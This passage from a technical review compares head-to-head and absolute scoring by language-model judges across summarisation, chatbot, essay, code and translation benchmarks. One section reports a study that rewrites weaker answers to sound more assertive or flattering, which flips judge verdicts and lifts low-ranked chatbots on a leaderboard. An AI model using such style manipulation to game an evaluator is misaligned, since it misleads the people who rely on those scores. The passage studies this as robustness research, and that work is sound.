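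Liu and colleagues tested whether the problem was simply that evaluators overuse certain scores. They adjusted an evaluator's coherence scores using the distribution of human scores. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points for short stories but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 for the SummEval summaries. They conclude that the evaluator's standards differ from people's. This is plausible, but the result doesn't show that the evaluator applies better standards when it compares texts.

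There are also reasons to doubt the training argument. The reward model used in preference tuning typically scores one answer at a time, so the model being tuned gets no direct practice at comparing. Liusie and colleagues also found that comparison greatly helped FlanT5, a family of models tuned on instructions without preference data. Preference tuning may add to comparison's advantage, but it can't be the only cause.

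### Agreement with people on MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues published the first widely used comparison of the two formats. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. GPT-4 judged the same answers in both formats, and the researchers converted its separate scores into wins, losses and ties. For the head-to-head format, they showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. They also tested GPT-4 on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots.

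| Votes counted | Head-to-head and humans | Scores and humans | Two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, with ties | 66% | 60% | 63% |
| First question, without ties | 85% | 85% | 81% |
| Follow-up, with ties | 66% | 59% | 67% |
| Follow-up, without ties | 85% | 84% | 82% |
| Chatbot Arena, with ties | 64% | 60% | – |
| Chatbot Arena, without ties | 87% | 85% | – |

Nearly all of the head-to-head advantage on MT-Bench comes from fewer ties. For the first question, GPT-4 and the human both chose a winner in 64% of head-to-head votes, compared with 58% when GPT-4 gave scores. In both formats, they agreed in 85% of those cases. These agreements make up 54% of all votes for head-to-head judging and 49% for scoring, a difference that accounts for about five of the six points between the formats.

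When GPT-4 chose a winner in both formats, it chose the same one 97% of the time. Head-to-head judging also produced verdicts on pairs that tied on scores, and these weren't guesses. Such pairs are probably harder than average, and agreement would have fallen if GPT-4 had chosen between them at random. Zheng and colleagues considered scoring good enough for the benchmark's published results, because it needs far fewer prompts.

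### Smaller models gain more

Liusie and colleagues tested open models of up to 13 billion parameters on summaries, dialogue replies and short texts generated from data. To score texts, a model gave each one a number from 1 to 10. To compare texts, it judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers ranked the texts by their share of wins. Comparing the 16 summaries of each SummEval article this way takes 240 judgements.

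The table shows Spearman's rank correlation with human ratings of the SummEval summaries, averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. It includes G-Eval's probability-weighted scores.

| Evaluator | Single score | G-Eval | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5, 3 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| FlanT5, 11 billion | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
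| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The single scores were close to useless, so almost any improvement would look impressive. For the two Llama models, G-Eval produced most or all of the gain without showing the model two summaries together. G-Eval's prompts were also more detailed, so the probabilities may not account for all of its gain. For the 3-billion-parameter FlanT5, though, comparison did far better than both alternatives. This is better evidence that comparison helps a model tell summaries apart, because probability-weighted scores seldom tie exactly.

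Pooling so many judgements helped comparison only slightly. When the 3-billion-parameter FlanT5 compared two summaries, in both orders, it agreed with the human coherence ranking 68.0% of the time. Using comparisons among all 16 summaries to rank each pair raised agreement to 70.9%.

Comparison did not always help. When the 3-billion-parameter FlanT5 judged whether a text kept the meaning of the data it described, its correlation was 0.39 with scoring and 0.13 with comparison. The benefit also depends on whether the goal is to judge individual texts or to rank whole systems. In a test on podcast summaries, comparison raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama's correlation for individual summaries from 0.03 to 0.37 but barely changed its ranking of systems (0.89 with scores, 0.88 with comparison), because averaging over 179 podcasts had already made its crude scores informative enough to rank them.

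### Sorting with comparisons

The number of pairs grows quickly as texts are added, so Liu and colleagues designed PairS to rank texts with fewer comparisons. It uses merge sort, a standard sorting method that combines two ranked lists by repeatedly comparing their top texts and moving the better one to a new list. The basic version needs at most 49 comparisons to rank 16 summaries, while judging every pair once takes 120. A more careful version keeps several possible rankings when the model's judgments are uncertain and selects the most likely one at the end.

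Sorting works only if preferences are mostly transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. Language models' preferences aren't always transitive, so the careful version of the sorting method considers alternatives.

The researchers compared PairS's rankings with human ratings of news summaries (News Room and SummEval) and stories (HANNA). These are average Spearman correlations across the qualities people rated, with ordinary scoring first and PairS second.

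| Evaluator | News Room | SummEval | HANNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.29 → 0.51 | 0.25 → 0.27 | 0.31 → 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.04 → 0.38 | 0.12 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.47 → 0.54 | 0.34 → 0.38 | 0.24 → 0.38 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.57 → 0.63 | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.34 → 0.43 |

GPT-4 Turbo improved on all three datasets with head-to-head judging. Tie-breaking probably doesn't explain most of its gain, because probability weighting also breaks ties and gave it correlations of only 0.57, 0.47 and 0.35. Neither small model benefited from head-to-head judging on the stories, perhaps because they struggled to process two long texts in one prompt.

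Factual consistency in SummEval was another exception. GPT-3.5's correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.45 with PairS, and Mistral's fell from 0.37 to 0.30. Human experts had given 86.7% of these summaries the top rating of 5, so in most pairs neither summary was rated better. Forcing the evaluator to pick a winner in such pairs creates differences that the human ratings don't contain. The same could happen with translations, since annotators find no errors in many of them.

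### Essay scoring

*LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) applied head-to-head comparison to student essays, for which users usually need a grade as well as a ranking. The essays came from US schools (ASAP) and from learners of English (TOEFL11). The evaluator compared 5,000 pairs of essays in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties.

A small neural network called RankNet then learned a score s for each essay, so that

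P(essay i beats essay j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring essay a 73% chance of winning. Thurstone's model uses the same idea with a slightly different curve. RankNet also receives a numerical representation of each essay's text, so it can learn which features of writing tend to win. Finally, the researchers stretched the scores so that the weakest essay received the lowest possible grade and the strongest the highest.

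They measured agreement with human grades using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises each error by the square of its size. The two baselines were an ordinary overall score and a combination of separate scores for several traits of the essay.

| Evaluator | ASAP: overall / traits / comparison | TOEFL11: overall / traits / comparison |
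|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.43 / 0.51 / 0.62 | 0.13 / 0.59 / 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.32 / 0.35 / 0.64 | 0.17 / 0.37 / 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 / 0.39 / 0.67 | 0.02 / 0.36 / 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.43 / 0.49 / 0.63 | 0.12 / 0.53 / 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 / 0.49 / 0.65 | 0.24 / 0.53 / 0.65 |

Comparison outperformed trait scoring in nine of ten tests and overall scoring in all ten, often by a wide margin. The format accounts for only part of these gains. An evaluator that orders essays well but grades them all too harshly gets a low kappa, and harsh grading is common among LLMs. Stretching the comparison scores across the full grade range helps avoid that penalty. Shibata and Miyamura acknowledge that it can also introduce errors, because the weakest essay in a strong group still gets the lowest grade.

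RankNet also contributed to the gain. Given the same GPT-4o verdicts, it agreed better with human grades than two methods that use only wins and losses. It could also grade essays the evaluator had never compared, with almost no loss of agreement on ASAP (0.629 against 0.630). Training the same network on the evaluator's numeric scores would be a fairer test of the format. Without that test or a count of tied scores, we can't tell how much of the gain came from breaking ties and how much from better discrimination.

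### GPT-5 on 7,000 matched pairs

Landesberg tested the formats more directly by having GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses both ways. In the scoring prompt, GPT-5 had to give one response a whole number from 0 to 100 without an explanation. In the head-to-head prompt, it had to answer A, B or tie and rate its confidence. It could answer tie only if the responses were "truly indistinguishable".

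One of the results is recovery, which measures how much an evaluator's choices improve on random ones:

recovery = (average quality of the evaluator's choices − average quality of random choices) / (average quality of the best choices − average quality of random choices)

Suppose choosing responses at random gives an average quality of 0.70 and always choosing the best gives 0.80. An evaluator whose choices average 0.76 gains 0.06 of the possible 0.10, so its recovery is 60%. Unlike accuracy, recovery falls more when the evaluator rejects a much better response than when it rejects a slightly better one.

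| Format | Pairs tied | Accuracy when not tied | Accuracy with ties as half right | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Head-to-head | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy controls, each with a deliberately unhelpful response. These controls raise the accuracy figures for both formats. If GPT-5 got 98% of them right in either format, its tie-adjusted accuracy on the remaining pairs was roughly 57% with scoring and 79% with head-to-head judging. The easy pairs therefore don't explain the advantage of head-to-head judging.

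When scoring, GPT-5 gave equal scores to both responses in 3,662 pairs where the reference labels rated one response better. When it judged these pairs head-to-head, it chose a winner in 97.9% of them, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Across the experiment, accuracy rose from 66.3% when the responses were close in quality to 94.1% when they were far apart.

Roughly 16 points of the 20-point gain in tie-adjusted accuracy, or four-fifths, came from breaking ties. The tied pairs made up about 58% of the pairs with a better response, and GPT-5's head-to-head accuracy on them was about 28 points above chance (0.58 × 28 ≈ 16). Breaking ties helped only because GPT-5 could tell the tied responses apart. The other four points came from pairs that had received different scores, where head-to-head judging was more accurate.

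Averaging repeated scores seems to be a weaker way to break the ties. In a separate test on 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five scores per response. Ties for first place fell from 99% to 29% of prompts, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. This suggests that seeing both responses gave GPT-5 information that scoring each one repeatedly did not.

The reference labels are scores that came with the dataset, and they may not be human judgements. According to Sood, GPT-5 produced the labels in a smaller public sample from related work. If the same is true here, "accuracy" partly measures whether GPT-5's judgements match its own labels.

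### Choosing the best of four

Developers often generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one an evaluator ranks highest. Landesberg first tested head-to-head judging for this task by combining the available verdicts for 3,741 prompts with four responses each. Recovery rose from 20.7% with scores to 51.3% with head-to-head verdicts, and the evaluator picked the best response 40.8% of the time instead of 31.8%. But very few prompts had verdicts for all six possible pairs, and Landesberg treats this result as exploratory.

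A stricter test used all six pairs for every prompt, and scoring did better:

| Evaluator | Prompts | Recovery with scores | Recovery with all six pairs | Recovery with four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The full set of comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as scoring. The four-pair version was meant to bring token use down to the level of scoring, but it still fell short.

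Choosing among four responses is harder than choosing between two because the pairwise verdicts have to be consistent. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A and all three beat D, then A, B and C each have two wins, and the result is another tie. It's unclear how much this explains, since Landesberg doesn't report how often such loops occurred.

With only 40 and 100 prompts, the differences may also be partly due to chance. For both evaluators, four comparisons gave better results than six, which is hard to explain if each comparison adds useful information. Recovery also varied more between tests than between formats. GPT-5's recovery with scores was 79.8% here but about 21% on the larger set of prompts. The strict test is therefore weak evidence that scoring is better for choosing among four responses, but it is a good reason not to assume that a gain on pairs will carry over to that task.

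How much an evaluator can gain from head-to-head judging also depends on the model. When Landesberg had five models score responses to 500 prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 gave tied scores to 59.7% of pairs and had a recovery of 47.7% in choosing the best of four responses. GPT-5.2 tied only 24.8% of pairs and had a recovery of 69.4%, so it has much less to gain from a head-to-head prompt.

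## What goes wrong in head-to-head judging?

Putting two outputs in one prompt creates problems that separate scoring avoids. One output has to come first, and the order can affect the verdict. A difference in style can also distract the evaluator from a difference in quality. The verdict leaves out information that two scores would contain. But some faults that researchers have found in head-to-head judging also affect absolute scoring.

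### Position bias and the standard control

Researchers usually control for position bias by judging every pair in both orders and counting a win only when the two verdicts agree. Zheng and colleagues did this for MT-Bench in 2023, and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses the same rule with GPT-5.1 as the judge. In the invented example below, an evaluator that tends to prefer whichever translation comes first compares systems A and B on five sentences.

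| Sentence | Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A wins |
| 2 | A | A | A wins |
| 3 | A | B | Tie |
| 4 | A | B | Tie |
| 5 | B | B | B wins |

A would win 80% of the comparisons if it always came first, but only 40% if B always did. With the control, A has two wins, B has one, and the other two sentences are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a win rate of 60%, the average of 80% and 40%.

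The control stops either system from benefiting from its place in the prompt, but it can't show which translation the evaluator would have preferred without position bias. The result for sentence 3 is a tie even if one translation is clearly better. An evaluator that always chose the first output would produce a tie for every pair, making all systems look equal.

### How often do current evaluators change their verdict?

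Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how often 17 evaluators changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. They used MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs with labels for objective correctness. These are some of the results:

| Evaluator | Verdicts changed, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
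| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

The best evaluators rarely change their verdict, and most change it less often than the 25% to 50% rate that the paper cites from earlier research. The researchers switched off or limited the models' reasoning, so the rates could differ in normal use.

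Some verdicts change at random, not because of the order. On MT-Bench, 94.3% of GPT-5.4 mini's repeated verdicts matched its usual verdict for the same pair, so chance may explain part of its 13.7% rate of changed verdicts. For Qwen3 8B, 99.5% matched, so nearly all its changes came from the order. Repeating the same prompt would make Qwen3 8B look extremely reliable without revealing this bias.

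The rates can be much higher for long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of creative texts and pairs of medical reviews, which averaged about 3,500 and 4,800 tokens respectively. Kimi-K2.6 chose a different text when the order was swapped on 10.6% of the creative pairs and 23.3% of the medical ones. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 46.0% and 55.6%. Tossing a coin would give 50%, so GPT-5.2's medical verdicts were no more stable than guesses. GPT-4o mini's rate on the creative pairs was 78.7%, so its verdicts there depended mostly on the order.

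In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot responses that contain advertising, eight evaluators changed an average of 31.4% of their verdicts when the order of the responses was swapped. Even the most consistent evaluator changed 24.4%. This measure is stricter because it also counts a tie that becomes a win after the swap.

A fixed correction for position bias wouldn't work, because evaluators lean in different directions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs of SummEval summaries. For 794 of those pairs it chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and for only one pair did it choose whichever came first. The order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 142 pairs, and it favoured the second summary much less strongly. A model's lean can also reverse between tasks. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), when GPT-5.4 mini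 was inconsistent about which of two school texts was easier to read, it favoured the first text 97% of the time, compared with 3% for student essays.

Absolute scores can also change with the order in which the score levels are listed. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) controls for this by rotating the levels so that each appears equally often in every position. The order of the levels doesn't directly favour either output, because it is the same for both. In head-to-head judging, however, a system that always comes first can gain an advantage on every input.

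### Do inconsistent verdicts spoil a ranking?

Brocai and Becker argue that critics of head-to-head judging put too much weight on inconsistent verdicts. Their argument uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength and uses the difference between two texts' strengths to calculate the chance that one beats the other. RankNet uses the same formula.

If the strengths differ by 0.2, A should win 55% of the time, so a verdict for B is not surprising. If they differ by 3, A should win 95% of the time, and a verdict for B is strong evidence of a mistake. Random errors on close pairs also tend to cancel out over many comparisons. A simple count of inconsistent verdicts gives the same weight to close pairs and pairs with a large difference in strength.

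To test this, Brocai and Becker had six small or medium-sized models compare school texts and student essays, with 200 texts in each set. Every model was more consistent when the human ratings were far apart. Gemma 3 12B kept its verdict on 57% of school-text pairs in the quarter with the closest human ratings and 96% in the quarter with the furthest apart. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of all pairs. Yet its ranking of the texts correlated with the human ranking at 0.68, about the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4 nano, which kept its verdict on 78%.

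This is a good defence of head-to-head judging for texts that vary widely in quality. The defence is weaker when someone is choosing between two strong systems, because most of their outputs will be close in quality. The researchers acknowledge that close pairs will matter more as evaluators improve, and also on leaderboards of similar models.

### When the worse answer looks better

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Comparative Trap* that seeing two outputs together magnifies an evaluator's preference for superficial qualities such as length and an authoritative tone. They tested this on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but doesn't follow it. In one pair, the instruction is to give an example of artificial intelligence. The correct answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, while the other gives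 a long list of applications.

The comparison set was 1,131 human judgements of ordinary answers from MT-Bench. Each cell below gives the accuracy of absolute scoring, head-to-head judging and PREPAIR, the proposed remedy, in that order.

| Evaluator | Adversarial pairs | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% / 36.1% / 54.2% | 51.6% / 60.7% / 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% / 48.6% / 70.8% | – |
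| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% / 68.0% / 78.1% | 61.7% / 67.2% / 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% / 77.7% / 80.9% | 54.6% / 67.9% / 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% / 85.9% / 86.2% | 52.3% / 69.4% / 69.5% |

Absolute scoring was more accurate than head-to-head judging on the adversarial pairs for all five evaluators, by 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 2 for GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, head-to-head judging was more accurate for the four GPT models, but a chart in the paper shows that Llama 3.1 8B did 12.6 points better with scoring.

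The MT-Bench comparison somewhat favours head-to-head judging, because the researchers used the evaluator's printed scores, which often tie. For the adversarial pairs, they instead weighted each possible score by its probability. They also tried weighted scores on 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench, where head-to-head judging was still more accurate. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the evaluator, its accuracy was 88.0%, against 75.7% for scoring. With GPT-4o, the figures were 93.9% and 90.2%. The study supports scoring for adversarial pairs and head-to-head judging for ordinary ones, at least with these evaluators.

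#### How PREPAIR works

The researchers read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on adversarial pairs. In 64 cases, the evaluator correctly described the bad answer's weakness but gave it too little weight and chose that answer anyway.

PREPAIR tries to prevent this by having the evaluator study each answer alone before comparing them:

1. The evaluator receives the instruction and answer A, and writes a short analysis.
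2. In a separate prompt, it does the same for answer B.
3. It then receives both answers and both analyses, and picks a winner.

In the vacuum-cleaner example, GPT-3.5 Turbo initially chose the list because it covered more applications. With PREPAIR, the model noted in its separate analysis that the instruction called for a single example, and it chose the correct answer.

Across six evaluators, including Claude 3 Haiku, PREPAIR raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs by an average of 11 points. The separate prompts seem to matter. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the same kind of individual analyses with both answers in view, its accuracy was 37.6%, compared with 54.2% with PREPAIR. GPT-4o was equally accurate either way, so stronger models may not need separate prompts.

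On MT-Bench, PREPAIR lowered accuracy by about three points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. It also needs an extra prompt to analyze each answer, but an evaluator can reuse each analysis, so comparing every pair among ten answers would take ten analyses and 45 verdicts.

#### Has the preference for length gone away?

Norman and colleagues suggest that length now influences verdicts much less. In their MT-Bench comparisons, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 evaluators. But better answers are often longer, so even a fair evaluator would probably show some correlation, and values this close to zero for every model may partly reflect how the researchers calculated the measure. They also used a single prompt, and MT-Bench contains no answers written to mislead the evaluator, so the result doesn't rule out length bias on adversarial pairs.

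### Adding distractions to weaker outputs

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured how easily a change of style could alter the verdict in each format. Their evaluators were two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In both formats, they used the probabilities of the possible answers. Head-to-head prompts allowed ties, and they combined the probabilities from both presentation orders.

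The researchers first recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each evaluator preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes. If the evaluator now preferred the rewritten answer, they counted that as a flip.

| Evaluator | Flips with scores | Flips head-to-head |
|---|---|---|
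| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

The average was about 35% for head-to-head judging and 9% for scores. All three kinds of rewriting had similar effects, and the larger models were no more resistant than the smaller ones.

An evaluator with a low flip rate isn't necessarily accurate. One that gave every answer a 5 would never flip, and clustered scores may also fail to reflect real differences. The rewriting may also have improved some answers. The researchers compared each evaluator's verdicts with its own earlier ones rather than with human preferences, so the MT-Bench test doesn't show which format is more accurate on ordinary pairs.

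Their second test is more convincing because it had objectively correct answers. Each prompt contained three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. One response followed all three, and the other broke at least one. Without distractions, the judges usually identified the better response in both formats. When the worse response sounded more assertive, scoring accuracy barely changed, but head-to-head accuracy fell sharply, especially if that response had broken only one or two instructions.

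The researchers also tried to manipulate a leaderboard of six chatbots by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked ones more assertive. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, these chatbots rose considerably under head-to-head judging and much less under scoring. But the ranking from scoring, though more stable, was wrong about GPT-4, the strongest of the six, which it had put in the bottom three alongside LLaMA-13B.

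#### Choosing between equal outputs

Head-to-head judging also picked winners when neither response deserved to win. In one test with the formatting prompts, both responses in each pair followed every instruction and differed only in style. The four evaluators tied 85% to 93% of these pairs when they gave scores, but only 2% to 7% when they judged head-to-head.

The problem is probably smaller under the standard control than the gap suggests. Tripathi and colleagues counted a head-to-head tie only when the evaluator chose that option, whereas the standard control also counts contradictory verdicts as ties. It's surprising that so many probability-weighted scores were identical, and the researchers may have rounded them.

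A high tie rate isn't always good. The ties were correct here because the responses were equally good at the task. But in Landesberg's matched pairs, GPT-5 often gave equal scores to responses that differed in quality, though it usually picked the better one when judging head-to-head.

### Cycles

Head-to-head verdicts can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Absolute scores can't form a cycle, because any three numbers have a consistent order. Cycles matter most when a leaderboard compares every system with one baseline. If the baseline is B, then A ranks above C, even though C beats A head to head.

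*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looked for cycles among systems on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard of this kind, where their win rates ranged from 14.7% for Mistral 7B to 51.3% for GPT-4o. Brocai and Becker note that the inconsistencies it found were concentrated among systems of similar quality. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that even GPT-4 has inconsistent preferences and that six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

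Estimates of how often cycles occur depend heavily on how a cycle is defined. On UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses, Tripathi and colleagues found inconsistent preferences in 10.8% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B. They counted every case in which A beat B and B beat C but A did not beat C, so their figures could include ties between A and C.

Brocai and Becker found no complete cycles for any of their six models on either set of texts. In most of the inconsistencies they found, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This can be reasonable, because two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one. They therefore see most of these inconsistencies as another sign of indecision on close pairs.

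Ranking three outputs in one prompt would rule out cycles among them, but the order of two outputs can then depend on the third. When Tripathi and colleagues replaced one of the three responses in such a prompt, Llama 3 70B reversed its ranking of the other two in 7.1% to 13.5% of cases, depending on where the replaced response appeared.

### What a win leaves out

A win doesn't show how much better the winning output is. A translation of a contract can lose because it gives the wrong expiry date or only because it sounds less natural, and both losses count the same. A system can therefore win most comparisons by small margins and still have lower average quality than its competitor if its few losses are severe.

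With many verdicts, the Bradley–Terry model can partly recover the size of the gap between A and B. If A beats B 60% of the time, the estimated gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If A wins 90% of the time, it is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. But these figures reflect how often A wins, not how serious B's errors are. If A is slightly better on every sentence and wins every time, the estimated gap is infinite.

The model can't recover the overall level of quality, because adding the same amount to both strengths leaves every probability unchanged. The same verdicts could therefore come from two excellent systems or two terrible ones. This matters when a company needs to know whether a translation is good enough to publish. One solution is to include an output of known quality in the comparisons, such as a translation that an editor considers barely acceptable. Another is the hybrid format, which also gives each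 output a score.

Absolute scores do indicate a level of quality, but evaluators differ greatly in harshness, as Sunkavalli's essay graders did, so a pass mark still needs checking against human judgements.

### Code and languages

Some of the apparent evidence against head-to-head judging comes from problems that scoring shares, or from unfair comparisons of the two formats. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) recommends scoring for software engineering. The researchers had LLM evaluators judge 450 responses to three tasks: translating code between programming languages, writing code from a description, and summarising code. Two people scored every response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a pair of responses as tied if their average scores differed by less than half a point.

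| Task | GPT-4o's scores: correlation with humans | GPT-4o head-to-head: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code | 0.79 | 57.3% |
| Writing code | 0.57 | 49.3% |
| Summarising code | 0.23 | 25.0% |

Random guessing among A, B and tie would be right 33.3% of the time. The head-to-head accuracy of 57.3% can't be compared directly with the correlation of 0.79, though it looks poor beside it. An evaluator can raise its correlation partly by recognising which tasks produced poor responses. Head-to-head accuracy covers only responses to the same instruction, and the evaluator must also call a tie whenever the human judges did. A fair test would convert GPT-4o's scores into wins, losses and ties for the same pairs.

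The paper also reports very low consistency when the order of each pair is swapped, but those figures can't be right as described. For code translation, G-Eval reportedly gave the same verdict in both orders for only 17.3% of pairs. When two verdicts disagree, at most one can be correct, so its accuracy could be no higher than 17.3% + 82.7%/2 = 58.7%, yet the paper reports 64.7%.

GPT-4o judged code summaries badly in both formats, which points to a fault in the evaluator rather than in either format. In one example, it gave full marks to a long step-by-step explanation when the task called for a concise summary.

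Language bias also affects both formats. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven evaluators choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. Some pairs had one answer in English and one in another language. The evaluators had instructions to ignore the language, but most still favoured the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in another language, Aya Expanse almost always favoured the English answer, while M-Prometheus usually favoured the one in the question's language.

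The researchers measured the preference for English as an evaluator's accuracy when the correct answer was in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. An evaluator that was right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second would have a preference of 20 percentage points. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove this bias, because it doesn't change which answer is in English.

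Evaluators tended to prefer answers they found less surprising, but this didn't fully explain the language bias, particularly for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. When both answers were in the same language, accuracy was highest for European languages and lowest for Swahili and Yoruba.

The study didn't test absolute scoring, so it can't show whether head-to-head judging makes language bias worse. It cites earlier research in which evaluators gave lower scores to texts in languages with less training data, whereas *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* found the opposite. When both outputs are in the same language, as two translations of a sentence normally are, a preference for one language can't decide the winner, but an evaluator that is weak in that language can still pick the wrong one.

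## Does head-to-head judging work better for translation?

Head-to-head judging usually ranks two translations somewhat better than separate judging does, but few researchers have tested this directly. At least three studies had the same language models judge the same translations both ways and compared the results with human labels, though each study separated the formats differently.

In *TransEvalnia*, Sproat, Zhao and Jones (2025) had a model write an evaluation of each translation on its own. The model then either scored each translation from 1 to 5 or saw both translations with their evaluations and picked the better one. Because only the last step differed, this is the cleanest of the three tests. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared head-to-head verdicts with scores calculated from the errors a model had marked in each translation. Popov and colleagues, who built the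 evaluator ORBIT, tested the hybrid format, in which the model sees two translations in one prompt but writes a separate error report for each.

The table shows how often each model ranked two translations the same way people did. The figures from Sproat and colleagues are averages over both presentation orders.

| Study and data | Evaluator | Judged separately | Judged together |
|---|---|---|---|
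| Sproat and colleagues, 47 English–Japanese pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 59% |
| | Qwen2.5 72B | 28% | 45% |
| Gao and colleagues, 1,317 English–Chinese pairs | DeepSeek-R1 | 29.8% | 64.3% |
| | QwQ-32B | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| Popov and colleagues, 300 English–Russian pairs | GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 68.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 73.3% |

Head-to-head judging was at least as accurate as absolute scoring in every row, but the largest gaps are misleading. In the first two studies, people had preferred one translation in every pair, so guessing would be right half the time. Results such as 28% and 29.8% almost certainly include many tied scores that counted as wrong. If DeepSeek-R1's error scores were right on 65% of the pairs whose scores differed, then 54% of all pairs would have been tied. Giving half credit for those ties would raise the accuracy from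 29.8% to about 57% and shrink the head-to-head advantage from 34 points to about 7.

The small English–Japanese set is also weak evidence by itself, since seven more correct pairs would have brought Sonnet's scoring up to its head-to-head level. But Sproat and colleagues also tested six larger sets of WMT translations, and scoring did worse than head-to-head judging on five of them. On the sixth, WMT's 2021 Japanese–English data, scoring was the best of all the methods tested.

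The ORBIT results are the most relevant to current practice because the models are recent and judge translations well one at a time. The advantage of head-to-head judging in these results ranges from nothing to 16 pairs out of 300. It was larger when the models rated accuracy and fluency separately. For Gemini 3 Flash, head-to-head judging raised agreement from 59.3% to 67.0% on accuracy and from 67.0% to 73.9% on fluency.

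### FiRE: one verdict for each quality

A plain verdict gives no reason why a translation won. FiRE therefore has an evaluator compare the two translations three times, once for each of these criteria:

- Faithfulness: whether the translation keeps the meaning, without omissions or additions.
- Fluency: whether it reads naturally and grammatically.
- Consistency of style: whether it keeps the tone and register of the source.

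The translation that wins more criteria wins overall. If they win equally many, faithfulness decides, then fluency, then style.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 1,600 pairs of English–Chinese translations and 1,600 pairs of Russian–Chinese ones. Six systems produced the translations from sentences in WMT's 2023 test set. Three annotators judged every pair on each criterion and overall, without a reference translation, and the majority judgment became the label. The annotators agreed well, but those for Russian–Chinese had only intermediate Russian and may have missed some errors of meaning.

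With DeepSeek-R1 as the evaluator, FiRE agreed with the annotators' overall preference on 65.3% of English–Chinese pairs and 70.1% of Russian–Chinese pairs, compared with 64.3% and 66.7% for a single overall verdict from the same model. Using three prompts raised accuracy by one to three points and also produced an explanation. But the gain isn't reliable. On a further set of Japanese–Chinese translations, GPT-4o was right on 85.1% of pairs with a single verdict and 80.5% with FiRE.

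#### Easy, hard and tied pairs

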